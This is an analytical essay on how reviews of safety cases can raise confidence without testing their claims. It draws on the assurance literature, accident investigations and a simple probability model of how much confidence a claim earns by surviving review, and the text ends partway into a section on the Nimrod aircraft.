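# Ritualized challenge of safety cases: reviews that raise confidence without testing the claims

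## What is a ritualized challenge to a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and defence, rail, oil and gas, car making and healthcare now use them too. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the surge of interest in safety cases for the most capable AI systems to 2024. Two leading developers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

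An author writes the safety case, a challenger looks for faults in it, and an approver uses it to decide whether the system may go into use. The challenger is needed because people tend to believe arguments they already favour. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) accept that this confirmation bias is a valid worry about any process that relies on people to judge a safety argument.

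A ritualized challenge is a review that looks like a test and makes people more confident, but would have ended the same way if the safety case had been wrong. Challengers raise objections, the author answers them, someone closes them, and the argument doesn't change. Safety engineers have a related term, "paper safety", which Feakins and colleagues describe as producing safety cases that merely confirm and rubber-stamp.

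### Three ways to object

*Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) works through a simple example in which operators type settings into a medical device on a keypad. The safety case includes the claim that the keypad's markings are unambiguous. The evidence is a design review in which experts found no ambiguities, and logs of use that show no user errors. Authors usually leave the inferences from evidence to claim unstated, but the paper writes them out. The first is that if a review reveals no ambiguities, the markings are unambiguous. The second is that if nobody observed any user errors, the markings are unambiguous. Both inferences look weaker once they are written out.

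A challenger can attack this argument at three points. A rebutting objection disputes the claim itself with a counter-example, such as two users reading the same key differently. An undermining objection disputes the evidence. Perhaps the experts reviewed an older design, or the logs are inaccurate. An undercutting objection accepts the evidence but disputes the inference. The logs may be accurate but cover too few trials, or unusual users or conditions, in which case an absence of errors is weak evidence about the markings.

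The assurance literature calls all of these "defeaters", though its vocabulary is not quite settled. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a more rigorous kind of safety case, uses only two kinds and counts inadequate evidence as undercutting. It also says that people evaluating a safety case should search for defeaters as deliberately as engineers search a critical system for hazards. Errors of inference are probably the hardest to find, since every statement in the argument can be true. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), which sorts objections into seven broad categories, describes logical fallacies as often subtle, implicit and difficult to identify.

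Goodenough and colleagues end their example with six specific objections and consider four of them eliminated. The other two remain because nobody has shown that the logged users or the conditions of use were typical. Goodenough and colleagues care more about these residual doubts than about the four successes, because an approver can see from them what is still missing.

### The life of a review comment

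The developer and a certification authority usually both review a safety case, the developer to check its own work and the authority to decide whether to accept it. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a study of how to automate such reviews, notes that most reviewers know less about the system than its developers do. So an author answering a reviewer's comment generally knows more about the system than the reviewer does.

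Take one of the two doubts left over in the keypad example and imagine its progress. A challenger writes that the logs cover only staff who had just finished a training course, and that untrained staff may read the markings differently. The author writes a response. Somebody records a disposition, which is the formal decision on the objection: accepted, rejected, noted, deferred. Last comes closure, when somebody marks the objection as needing no further work. If the challenge is a working one, something from this list has happened along the way:

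- The author narrows the claim (the markings are unambiguous *to trained staff*) or withdraws it.
- The author adds evidence, say a new trial with untrained staff.
- The manufacturer changes the system and relabels the keys.
- A named person openly accepts the doubt as a risk.
- The author refutes the objection with evidence, for instance a roster showing that half the people in the logs had never had the training.

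When an objection is refuted, the argument rightly stays the same, because the objection was wrong. But suppose the author replies only that the trial followed the approved protocol, and the challenger, who has forty other comments to get through, lets the objection be closed. Nothing on the list has happened, yet the log entry looks the same as the one for a refuted objection, with one objection, one response and the status "closed".

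A reader can tell the two apart only from the written reasons. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, therefore recommends recording who reviewed the case, when, and how the author dealt with each comment, especially when a comment was rejected and nothing changed. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a proposal for a standard record of each objection, likewise says that reasons for dismissing an objection should be recorded so that a later reviewer can audit them. It also warns of "confidence-inflating" objections, which make an evaluation look more thorough than it was.

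The club's worked example shows how hard the distinction can be to draw. The claim is that a team has identified all the threats to a system through a structured brainstorm. One challenge is that a structured brainstorm is a poor method, and the reply is that standards recommend it. Another challenge produces an actual threat missing from the team's register, and the reply is that this threat is unrealistic in the system's operating environment. Both replies succeed, and the original argument is unchanged.

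The reply about the operating environment might be a good refutation if the description of that environment rules the threat out, though the claim should then read "all *realistic* threats". The reply about standards is weaker, because this brainstorm may have missed something even if standards recommend brainstorms in general. Both exchanges would look equally tidy in an audit trail. The example is meant to illustrate a diagram notation, so it supports only limited conclusions.

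### What practitioners report

Companies rarely publish their safety cases, which often contain trade secrets, so researchers learn much of what they know about review by asking people who do it. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners about assurance cases, a wider category that covers properties such as security as well as safety. They averaged 16 years of experience in assurance, across industries from cars and aviation to nuclear power. Sixteen had worked as reviewers and 14 as authors, but only five as approvers. One interviewer asked everyone the same questions, and two analysts labelled the transcripts independently. The analysts agreed on 57% of the detailed labels at first and on 97% after discussion.

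All 19 interviewees used some form of review to gain confidence in a case. Twelve had used explicit objections and nine had used checklists. Only two had applied a numerical method to a real system, and 13 had a low opinion of such methods. Five interviewees described checking at each step of the argument whether the premises support the conclusion. They usually contrasted this with reviews that catch problems with spelling, notation and style. The study does not establish how much of the reviewing examined the argument.

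Twelve of the 19 said they prepare cases to comply with a standard, a regulation or a contract. The same number said they do it to set out the argument in an orderly way, and most gave more than one motive. One recalled starting only because a standard required it and later finding the exercise much more important than that. In many organisations, then, the document has to exist whether or not anybody wants to learn from it, although compliance as a motive doesn't make a review hollow.

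How the interviewees said they use the results is more suggestive. Fourteen used them to communicate with managers, regulators and other interested parties, eight to fix problems, and six to support a decision to deploy. The questions were open-ended, so interviewees may have used the results in ways they didn't mention, as Diemert and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, more than twice as many mentioned communication as mentioned deployment decisions.

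The most cited barrier to assessing confidence was extra work (13 people), followed by a lack of usable guidance (12). Nine people questioned how to become confident in the assessment method itself, especially since it is unclear when to stop looking for objections. Seven pointed to safety culture. Organisations avoid assessments because they take effort and may turn up unwelcome results that require even more work.

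One interviewee said their organisation had written a safety case for each release of a product. When it first tried a method built around doubting every part of the argument, it found about 25 problems it had not seen before, roughly a dozen of them hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, with no data to support it, but it compares two approaches within the same organisation, and the earlier safety cases had evidently not led anyone to find those problems.

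However, 17 of the 19 participants said that confidence assessment had helped their projects. They have reasons to think well of their own profession, and Diemert and colleagues recruited them through their own professional networks, so the results describe only this group. The study also doesn't report how often reviews changed a system or stopped a release, which would be the most useful figure.

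### Probative blindness

*Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) offers the closest thing to a theory of this failure. It distinguishes three things that safety work can do: make a system safer directly (ensurance), improve knowledge of how safe it is (assessment), and demonstrate its safety to others (assurance). A safety case review is supposed to provide both assessment and assurance. The failure begins when the review stops providing assessment but continues to provide assurance as before.

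They define a probatively blind activity as one that gives people "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". The term applies to one occasion, with particular people at a particular time, and never to a technique in general. Laboratory tests, inspections and risk workshops can be probatively blind, as can reviews. A ritualized challenge is a probatively blind review of a safety case.

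To find instances, Rae and Alexander took four well-investigated accidents: the battery fires on Boeing's 787, the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and a series of deaths in an Australian home insulation programme. From the official reports and supporting documents they listed every safety activity that came before each accident. Then they tried to explain each one away. Perhaps the activity never took place. Perhaps it did reveal the danger, and people knew but failed to act. Perhaps nobody had meant it to reveal anything, as with a poster campaign. Or perhaps it had no bearing on this accident. Sixteen activities survived all four alternatives, and Rae and Alexander coded the passages about them for common themes. They came out with seven conditions under which they think probative blindness arises:

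- People already believe firmly that the system is safe, because of its operating record, somebody's reputation or earlier analyses.
- The aim has drifted from safety to compliance, so that managers follow whether the activity took place and lose interest in what it found.
- Success means finding no problems.
- Senior people want certainty and closure, and their staff oblige.
- The team lacks the skills, the information or the right technique to find anything.
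- Those who do the safety work sit apart from those who design or run the system.
- Nobody has the time or money to fix a problem if one does turn up, or admitting to it would cost somebody their reputation.

Belief in a system's safety can grow as earlier analyses accumulate. On the 787, the battery maker concluded from a single documented test that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to others. A subcontractor based its risk figures on that conclusion, Boeing relied on the subcontractor's work, and federal inspectors then reviewed an analysis that had already been endorsed three times. Each review looked like a further check, but none of them tested the assumption that a short circuit would stay within one cell.

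Rae and Alexander offer the seven conditions as cautious hypotheses, and they are right to be cautious because they chose accidents already thought to involve mistaken beliefs and had no comparison group of similar projects that ended well. They also note that these conditions exist in many organisations that work with safety-critical systems, perhaps most. That is worrying, but it also makes the conditions less useful for diagnosis. If nearly everybody wants closure and expects good news, these traits can't distinguish reviews that miss mistaken beliefs from sound ones.

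### What it is not

Reviews can fail in several other ways, which need different remedies. The simplest is that no review takes place. The keypad markings then go unchecked, but no one is reassured by a review, and anyone who asks for the report will discover that there isn't one.

A review can also be fraudulent, as when the experts notice that users confuse two keys but write that they found nothing. A ritualized challenge, by contrast, can happen without anyone lying. Rae and Alexander admit that the actions in historical records aren't enough to distinguish the two, since a reasonable act on a false belief may look identical to a reckless act on a true one. They therefore assume that people acted reasonably on what they believed. This assumption excludes fraud, so their study doesn't measure how common fraud is.

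A review may find the fault and convince everyone, but still change nothing because people lack the will or resources to act. Rae and Alexander call this "neither blind nor safe". Tougher questions from the challenger would not help.

An honest review can also find nothing because there is nothing to find. For example, competent people examine the current keypad design, try it on a fair range of users and find no ambiguity, but would have caught one if it existed. This case is the hardest to tell from a ritual using the written record, and Rae and Alexander's own test misclassifies it.

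### Why unchanged belief is the wrong test

Their definition compares confidence with knowledge, and both are hard to determine from an accident report. In practice, they use a simpler criterion, which is whether the activity changed what key decision-makers believed about safety. An activity that was meant to be informative but changed no such belief counts as blind.

By that criterion, the honest keypad review is also blind, because the approver expected the markings to be fine, the experts confirmed it, and nobody's beliefs changed. Any sound review of a safe system by people who already think it safe will fail in the same way, so an organisation's reviews would look worse as its designs improved.

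The criterion also fails in the other direction, because rituals do change beliefs by making people more confident. Rae and Alexander describe this in the shuttle programme, where each review of falling foam debris renewed confidence that the risk was low. In the insulation programme, they found that a series of risk workshops played down existing concerns about training and workplace safety until these disappeared from the risk register. Rae and Alexander still class the workshops as probatively blind, even though beliefs had changed a good deal, in the wrong direction. That classification seems right, but it doesn't follow from their criterion.

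Little of this matters for the four accidents, since the danger was real in every case and an unshaken belief in safety was a mistake. It would matter in the research they recommend next, which would study ordinary operations, where no accident has happened, and detect blindness by the absence of changed belief. They ask how often safety activities lead to significant changes in design or operation. A low rate might mean that the reviews are ceremonies, but it might equally mean that the designs are already good when they reach review.

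Their introduction contains a better criterion. They observe that regulators tend to assume that any activity that shows a system to be safe would also have exposed a danger if there were one. An activity is probatively blind when that assumption fails, so the test is whether the result would have been different if the claim had been false.

Suppose the keypad review has the same experts, deadlines, documents and incentives, but newcomers really do confuse two of the keys. For the review to end differently, somebody has to notice the confusion, and the team has to attribute it to the keypad rather than to a flaw in the trial. Whoever receives the bad news must not demand stronger proof than they would for good news. The doubt must also reach the approver without being reduced to a line on a slide. Rae and Alexander found breakdowns at each of these points in the accidents they studied. Any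 one breakdown is enough to make the outcome the same whether or not the keys are confusing.

Under this criterion, an honest review that changed nothing still passes if it would have changed something had the case been flawed. A ritual that makes people more confident fails. Motive doesn't matter, so a sincere, hard-working panel that lacks the expertise to recognise an ambiguous marking fails just as a cynical one does. The panel's review is a *ritualized* challenge, and not merely a weak one, because it leaves people more confident than before, whereas a review that everybody knows to be useless misleads no one.

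Nobody can directly observe whether a review would have raised the decisive objection if the claim were false, because the claim was either true or false at the time and the review happened only once. The answer also depends on how the claim is false. The same panel might be sure to spot a badly drawn symbol and have no chance of spotting a key that registers twice when pressed once. So instead of a single yes or no, a review has a detection probability for each kind of error, which is its chance of raising the decisive objection to that error.

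The keypad example itself shows the temptation to dodge the hypothetical. Goodenough and colleagues raise the doubt that the experts' review might have been deficient, then treat it as eliminated because the review followed accepted practice for reviews of that kind. This is harmless as an illustration of their notation. But following accepted practice doesn't show that the review could have found an ambiguity, because a review can follow it exactly and still have the wrong reviewers.

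### Ritual and its uses

Capable people put effort into a review that can't find anything partly because it makes them feel better. In *The fetish of technique*, Wastell (1996) studied a mail-order company that tried to introduce SSADM, a structured method for developing information systems. The staff applied it rigidly and mechanically, and it got in the way of creative thinking. Wastell argues that the method had become a "social defence", a set of organisational rituals whose main function is to contain anxiety. Developers faced a daunting task and felt powerless. A supposedly all-powerful method let them deny that feeling, but it also kept them from the learning that the task required.

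This evidence comes from one company developing ordinary business software, so applying it to safety reviews is an analogy. Rae and Alexander draw that analogy, and it fits their own evidence. In all four cases, senior managers worried about safety and asked for reassurance, and their organisations provided it.

In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, Michael Power examines the demand for audits from outside an organisation. Since the early 1980s, auditing in Britain and North America has spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment, which Power attributes to political demands. LSE, the London university where Power teaches, summarises the finding as a shift in how institutions govern, with audit expanding far beyond its old role as a neutral way of gathering and evaluating evidence. If that is right, an organisation may need to be able to say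 that somebody has checked, whatever the check found. Either this public demand or the anxiety Wastell describes among developers would keep a review going for years even if it never found a fault.

AI safety researchers have begun to worry about the same thing. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that well-meant compliance regimes can become box-ticking, and proposes seven countermeasures, including random spot-audits and a public channel for corrections. It concedes that well-resourced actors may still produce convincing but hollow paperwork, and aims only to make hollow compliance visible and costly.

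A reasonable reply to this criticism is that visible safety work has legitimate social uses, and Rae and Alexander accept much of it. They call it "normal and necessary" for safety activities both to find out whether a system is safe and to demonstrate that it is, because the law, customers and senior management require demonstration. People who must rely on a system they can't inspect need to be shown something. Preparing for a review can also be useful regardless of what the challenger does. One of Diemert and colleagues' interviewees valued the safety case because it tied hundreds of pages of scattered documents into one argument. Such a review has value even if it finds no faults.

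The reply justifies holding the review, but not counting it as evidence. A meeting that gets everyone to read the same documents may be well worth holding, and it doesn't mislead an approver who knows that this is all it did. The harm comes when the approver takes the meeting as proof that the keypad is safe. SCSC suggests that one way to separate these two uses of a review is to change what counts as success. On its view, a well-built case that fails to establish its main claim is still successful, because people learn from it that the system has not yet been shown to be safe. An organisation that rewards its authors and challengers on those terms can still demonstrate safety to the outside world, and it gives them less reason to make every demonstration come out well.

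## How much confidence does a survived challenge earn?

Suppose an approver has a thousand claims like the one about the keypad, and 900 of them are true. The approver can't tell which, so they start with 90% confidence in each. A challenger reviews them all. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that the challenger raises the decisive objection to a false claim. Let c be the chance that this objection, once raised, leads the author to withdraw the claim or the approver to refuse it. Assume for now that the review never overturns a true claim.

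If d is 0.8 and c is 1, the challenger raises the decisive objection against 80 of the 100 false claims, and all 80 fall. The survivors are 900 true claims and 20 false ones, so a surviving claim is true with probability 900/920, or 97.8%. If c is 0.1, the challenger raises the same 80 objections, but only 8 claims fall. The other 92 false claims survive, so confidence in a surviving claim should be 900/992, or 90.7%.

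The general rule is simpler in odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. A true claim always survives this review and a false one survives with probability 1 − dc, so Bayes' theorem gives:

odds after survival = odds before × 1/(1 − dc)

The factor is 5 in the first case and about 1.09 in the second. An approver who assumes the first case when the second is true will put the remaining doubt at 2.2%, about a quarter of the correct figure of 9.3%.

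Because d (the chance that the challenger finds a fault) and c (the chance that a decisive objection has any effect) are multiplied, a better challenger can't make up for a low c. If only one decisive objection in ten has any effect, surviving a challenge from someone who never misses a fault raises confidence from 90% to only 90.9%. An organisation in that position would gain more from rules that make findings binding than from better reviewers.

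Reviews also overturn true claims. A challenger may be persuasive but wrong, or a nervous approver may reject any claim that draws an objection. If a review overturns a true claim with probability f, the factor becomes (1 − f)/(1 − dc). Every case in the table starts from 90% confidence.

| d | c | f | Factor | Confidence after survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 5.00 | 97.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.67 | 93.8% |
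| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.50 | 93.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 90.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.09 | 90.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.87 | 88.7% |

Surviving a challenge is no evidence for a claim when f equals dc, because true and false claims are then rejected at the same rate. In a ritualized challenge, the two are usually equal because both are near zero, but they would also be equal if a panel rejected 40% of claims at random. When f is larger than dc, survival is evidence against the claim. This could happen if candid authors are stopped for the doubts they list, while polished but mistaken cases pass.

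A safety case also contains many claims, so differences in confidence in each claim compound. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) worked through a fragment of a case arguing that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of helping cyberattackers. All seven of its components had to hold, so reaching 95% confidence overall required 99.3% confidence in each. If seven independent components start at 90% each, confidence in the whole is 48%. A review with c at 1 raises that to 86%, and one with c at 0.1 to 51%.

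### Objections that always get an answer

The formula doesn't include the number of objections raised. Only the decisive objection matters, and a review can log many objections without raising that one.

Suppose the keypad's author, asked to show that the case has faced criticism, picks twenty objections that have good answers, such as whether the logs belong to a different product or whether the experts signed their report. The author could answer all twenty equally well whether the markings are clear or newcomers confuse two of the keys. So even together, the answers don't change the odds that the markings are clear.

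The same idea appears in a standard measure of evidence. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) recommends using a measure such as the statistician I. J. Good's to judge how well an item of evidence discriminates. Good's measure divides the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false, then takes the logarithm. If the evidence is "this claim survived review", the result is the logarithm of the factor above. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the values for independent reviews can be added together, and an objection with a guaranteed answer adds zero.

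This kind of selection can happen without bad faith. A challenger who has to complete a form by a deadline will tend to write down the objections that come to mind, which are often ones the author has already considered. An approver can check for this by asking, for each objection, whether the author would have given the same answer if the objection had been right, in which case the exchange did not test the claim.

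### Several reviews

One review with dc = 0.5 halves the number of false claims that get through, so three independent reviews leave an eighth of them on average. Of the 100 false claims, 50 survive the first review, 25 the second and 12.5 the third, and confidence rises from 90% to 98.6%. If the second and third reviews repeat the first, the approver still has three signatures, but the later reviews catch nothing new, so 50 false claims remain and confidence stops at 94.7%.

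This can happen even when reviewers don't copy each other. Suppose half the false claims contain obvious errors, which any reviewer catches 80% of the time, and half contain obscure ones, which any reviewer catches 20% of the time. Each review still has an average dc of 0.5. Three reviewers who never speak to one another leave about 26 false claims, nearly all obscure, and confidence reaches 97.2%. The first review catches most of the obvious errors, and a fourth reviewer with the same background would add little. The successive endorsements of the Boeing 787 battery analysis were close to the worst case because they shared one untested assumption.

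Littlewood and Wright used a probability model to show that two different arguments for the same claim do not always give more confidence than one of them alone. Together they can even give less, if the second casts doubt on part of the first. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) describes this work.

Barrett and colleagues propose a sequence of reviews that seems designed to avoid repetition. The team first searches for faults in its own case, then colleagues from elsewhere in the organisation do, and then outsiders do. They justify this by analogy with a courtroom, where the biases of defence and prosecution pull in opposite directions and largely cancel out. They also cite an outside review that found a risk of inadvertent launch in a missile defence system. A participant attributed the finding partly to the evaluators' different mindset.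 One success can't show how independent outside reviewers usually are, and outsiders who work from the developer's own documents and test results share any errors in them.

### Counting closed objections

Goodenough and colleagues measure confidence in a claim by listing the objections to it and counting how many the claim's author has eliminated. They write the result as i out of n and call it a Baconian probability, after Francis Bacon, who argued that a hypothesis gains support as investigators rule out the ways it could be wrong.

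Padding the list of objections can inflate a safety case's score. If a case has resolved 3 of 5 objections, and someone adds twenty easy ones and answers them all, the score rises from 60% to 92% (23 of 25), even though the two objections that nobody could answer remain.

Goodenough and colleagues would say that this reader has misread the score. They insist that i out of n isn't a fraction and can't be reduced like one, and that people can infer little from it about how likely the claim is to be true. Their example is a small program made of four blocks of code. One successful test runs through three of the blocks, which gives 3 out of 4. The program also has two possible paths, and the same test covers one of them, which gives 1 out of 2. The evidence is identical and one doubt remains in both versions, so the remaining doubt is what matters. On this reading, padding achieves nothing, because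 two doubts remain before and after.

The score guards well against padding, but less well against a challenger who finds nothing important. If d is close to zero, the list may contain five minor objections with five good answers, which scores 5 out of 5. Goodenough and colleagues call a full score "total (Baconian) confidence", while warning that the list of doubts is never complete. The score measures progress through the list but not the list's quality, which is what a ritualized challenge lacks.

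In the NASA report *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, Graydon (2016) objects to counting survived challenges. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who formalised Bacon's idea, ranked tests by their power to expose a false hypothesis and made each test include all the earlier ones. To establish that bees can see colour, for example, an experimenter varies the shape of the food source, then its smell as well, and so on. A hypothesis that passes the fourth test has always survived more than a hypothesis that passes only the third. But these are ranks, like places in a race, so they can't meaningfully be added, or compared between hypotheses that faced different tests.

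The safety version drops the ordering and counts every objection as one. Graydon gives the example of a claim that rests on software test results. One objection is that the testers tested the wrong version, and another is that random memory errors corrupted the report while somebody was typing it. The two count equally, though only the first deserves much worry. According to Graydon, proponents reply that developers wouldn't list trivial objections to make themselves look good. Even if that is true, two honest analysts can split the same doubt into different numbers of objections, as the program example shows. Graydon found no study of whether these differences are small enough to ignore in practice.

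Others have calculated with the scores despite the warning against treating them as fractions. Graydon describes a proposal by Duan and colleagues that uses the numbers of eliminated and remaining doubts to define a beta distribution, a standard curve for showing uncertainty about a proportion. With 3 doubts eliminated and 2 remaining, the curve's average is 0.6. Adding the twenty easy objections to the eliminated doubts raises it to 0.92.

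### Severe tests

Graydon quotes David Schum, who extended Cohen's ideas to legal evidence, as writing that a generalisation earns support when it "survives our best attempts to show that it is invalid". The attempts have to be our best ones, and a count of objections doesn't show whether they were.

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo makes this condition precise. On Mayo's account, a claim has passed a severe test if the result agrees with the claim and the test would very probably have produced a worse result had the claim been false. For a safety case review, dc is the chance of a worse result if the claim is false. A ritualized challenge has almost no severity because its dc is close to zero.

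Mayo's account and the odds formula agree about rituals but treat the 90% differently. Mayo doesn't assign probabilities to hypotheses, so severity describes how well a review has probed a claim and needs no starting figure, which helps an approver who doesn't know where the 90% came from. Severity also isn't the probability that the claim is true, so an implausible claim can survive a severe review and still be implausible. If a claim has only a 1% chance of being true and survives a review with dc = 0.95, the formula gives it a chance of about 17%.

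Safety engineers have drawn on both traditions. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) compare objections in a safety argument to attempts at falsification in science, and note that Bayesian methods offer a way to choose among theories that nobody has yet falsified. They want a review to continue until the people responsible are confident that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision. But a poor search can also find no doubts, so a team needs some idea of d to decide whether to stop.

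### Does removing an objection restore confidence or raise it?

Barrett and colleagues leave open whether confidence should return to its earlier level or end up higher when a challenger raises an objection and the author eliminates it. The formula gives different results depending on whether the original figure already allowed for the problem and whether the author's reply could have failed.

Suppose the approver had considered from the start that untrained staff might misread the keypad, and 4 of the 10 percentage points of doubt concerned this objection. The author then settles it with the roster that shows untrained staff in the logs. This removes those 4 points, so confidence rises from 90% to 90/96, or 93.8%. The original formula gives the same result with dc = 0.4, because the exchange would have exposed 40% of the ways the claim could be false.

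Now suppose the approver had never thought about untrained staff, so the 90% covered only other problems. When the objection is raised, the approver judges that it has a 10% chance of being right, whether or not anything else is wrong. Confidence should immediately fall to 81%. If the roster then rules the objection out, confidence should return to 90% but go no higher, because the review has only corrected an oversight in the starting figure.

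A weak answer leaves confidence lower than it was before the objection. If the author replies only that the trial followed the approved protocol, confidence should stay at 81% even though the log lists the objection as closed, because the author could have given that reply whether or not untrained staff misread the keys. A reply that would fail half the time against a sound objection brings confidence back up to about 85%. An approver can therefore finish a review with every objection closed and good reason to be less confident than before, although people in that position often become more confident, for psychological reasons that the formula doesn't include.

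Sometimes the objection is right and the author changes something. Goodenough and colleagues describe a system that occasionally fails in the cold. Its developers can either fix it or narrow the claim to temperatures above freezing. Neither the old confidence nor the survival factor carries over, because the old claim didn't survive. The repaired system needs a fresh estimate, and it isn't obvious whether that should be higher or lower than the old one. Finding a real fault is reassuring about d, but it also shows that the design contained at least one, and nobody has yet reviewed the repair.

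Barrett and colleagues are right not to pick a single rule. Raising confidence every time someone closes an objection would credit the protocol reply as much as the roster. But a rule that only restores lost confidence would give no credit for settling a doubt the approver had all along.

### Numbers that nobody has

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) gives strong reasons for caution about calculating an organisation's confidence and printing the result on the front page. Graydon and Holloway found twelve proposed methods of calculating confidence in safety cases and similar arguments, described in fifteen papers. They reproduced the papers' examples where they could, then altered them to see whether the method would produce an implausible answer.

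Nine of the twelve failed the test. Graydon and Holloway could not apply it to the other three, because two came without a worked example they could reproduce and the third had an unsuitable one, so those three had not passed it.

In one counterexample, a system has 21 hazards. When the evidence about one of them changes from good to very bad, the calculated support for the whole safety claim drops only from 0.80 to 0.77. The good evidence about the other hazards hides the bad evidence, much as the twenty easy objections hid the two hard ones. If the analyst then groups nineteen of the hazards together as one, support falls to 0.08, even though the system and the evidence haven't changed. In another method, an analyst who almost completely distrusts the list of hazards still gets 86% confidence that the system is safe, compared with 90% for one who trusts it almost completely.

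Bloomfield and Rushby reply in their 2025 report that their newer method avoids these counterexamples. Reviewers must check the logic and explore objections before anyone calculates anything, and the method combines claims differently depending on how they relate to one another. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend their earlier formulas for general use, because those gave very low confidence for almost any large argument. They also point out that words can mislead as badly as numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. This is a reasonable argument for using numbers, but their method still depends on probabilities that assessors or other experts must estimate.

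Graydon and Holloway criticized the inputs to all twelve methods because the papers often called for expert judgment and none gave substantial evidence that such judgments are trustworthy enough. Barrett and colleagues sought more reproducible estimates by having 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play different experts and converge on a figure. For seven of eight objections to a cyber safety case, the panel put the chance that the objection was right at between 62% and 73%. Repeated runs differed by only a few points. On 100 general forecasting questions, the panel was better calibrated than a human forecasting site. But as Graydon and Holloway remark, a method that always answers "medium" would also be perfectly repeatable. Fifty copies of one model may share blind spots, too. The panel estimated the chance that an objection was right, not the chance that a challenger would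 raise it or that anybody would act on it.

The odds formula behaves sensibly in extreme cases, giving no credit when c is zero and complete certainty when d and c are both 1. But it has the same weakness, because nobody appears to have measured d, c or f for real safety case reviews, or how strongly successive reviewers' errors overlap. The starting confidence is also usually somebody's judgment. Of these quantities, d may be the easiest to estimate, for example by planting known faults.

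Counting how often reviews overturn claims isn't enough to tell how much confidence a surviving claim deserves. Suppose 90% of an organisation's claims are true before review, and review overturns 5% of all claims. If the review catches half of the false claims and overturns no true ones, surviving it doubles the odds that a claim is true. If it overturns true and false claims alike at a rate of 5%, surviving it leaves those odds unchanged. To tell these cases apart, somebody has to find out later which of the claims were true.

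## How do objections get closed without changing the argument?

A decisive objection has no effect if someone closes it before it is applied to the argument. There are at least seven ordinary ways to do this, and each is sometimes the right choice. For example, if a challenger objects that untrained staff may misread the keypad, the author could reply with any of these dispositions.

| Disposition | When it is legitimate | What the record must contain |
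|---|---|---|
| Noted | The comment affects no claim | Who decided that, and why |
| Out of scope | Somebody else is responsible for the problem | That person's name and their agreement to take it on |
| Reworded | The new wording states the same doubt more clearly | Both wordings, and the challenger's agreement |
| Covered by a procedure | The procedure would catch this particular fault | Evidence that it can |
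| Deferred to the next issue | The system can run safely until the answer arrives | An owner, a date, and the limits on use until then |
| Accepted risk | People understand the risk and can't reasonably remove it | Its estimated size, the reasons, a named person with authority, and a date to reconsider |
| Sent back for more proof | Obtainable evidence could settle the question | What that evidence is, who will get it, and what happens to the system meanwhile |

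Marking an objection "Noted" takes the least effort, because nobody has to decide whether the objection is right. That is fine for a remark that the key symbols come from an older model, but not for the objection about untrained staff, because the claim depends on whether that objection is true. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* describes an abattoir that scored 11 out of 100 in a hygiene inspection in 1994, when anything under 66 was unacceptable. A recommendation to close the abattoir was passed to higher levels, but nothing happened. The same inspector returned in April 2005 and found much the same problems. That September, contaminated meat from the abattoir caused an outbreak of illness.

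Calling the objection out of scope may be fair if training is the hospital's job. But the hospital has to know that the keypad's safety now depends on its training, and someone there has to have agreed to that.

Rewording an objection is harder to spot. Suppose a reviewer objects that newcomers may confuse the keys, and the log records this as "consider further guidance on keypad use". The author can add a paragraph to the manual and close the logged item, though nobody has found out whether newcomers confuse the keys.

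People can carefully follow a procedure that is unable to find the fault. The maker of the Boeing 787's batteries scanned every battery for debris and wrinkled windings, and rejected fewer than 1%. According to Rae and Alexander, investigators later found that the scanners' resolution was too low to show either defect. When they took apart batteries that had been in service, they found many such defects.

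Deferral is reasonable if the manufacturer sells the device only to hospitals with trained staff until a new trial is complete. Without such a limit, the approver has accepted the device in the hope that the trial will go well.

Accepting a risk means admitting that the objection is at least partly right, so the claim should change to include the exception. NASA defined an accepted risk as one that people knew and understood, that they could not completely eliminate, and whose circumstances were unlikely to recur, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). But the board found that the space shuttle's safety staff frequently accepted critical risks without qualitative or quantitative support.

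A request for more proof, such as "Try the keypad on twenty new nurses," is fair if the challenger can meet it. It is unfair to tell a challenger who has no access to nurses, "Show us that this is a real problem." The proof also has to arrive in time to affect the decision. Before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the first three laboratory tests found the well's cement unstable, and people blamed the tests. The fourth test finished after the crew had used the cement.

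### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod was a British maritime reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. XV230 was the first to enter service with the Royal Air Force, in October 1969. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died.

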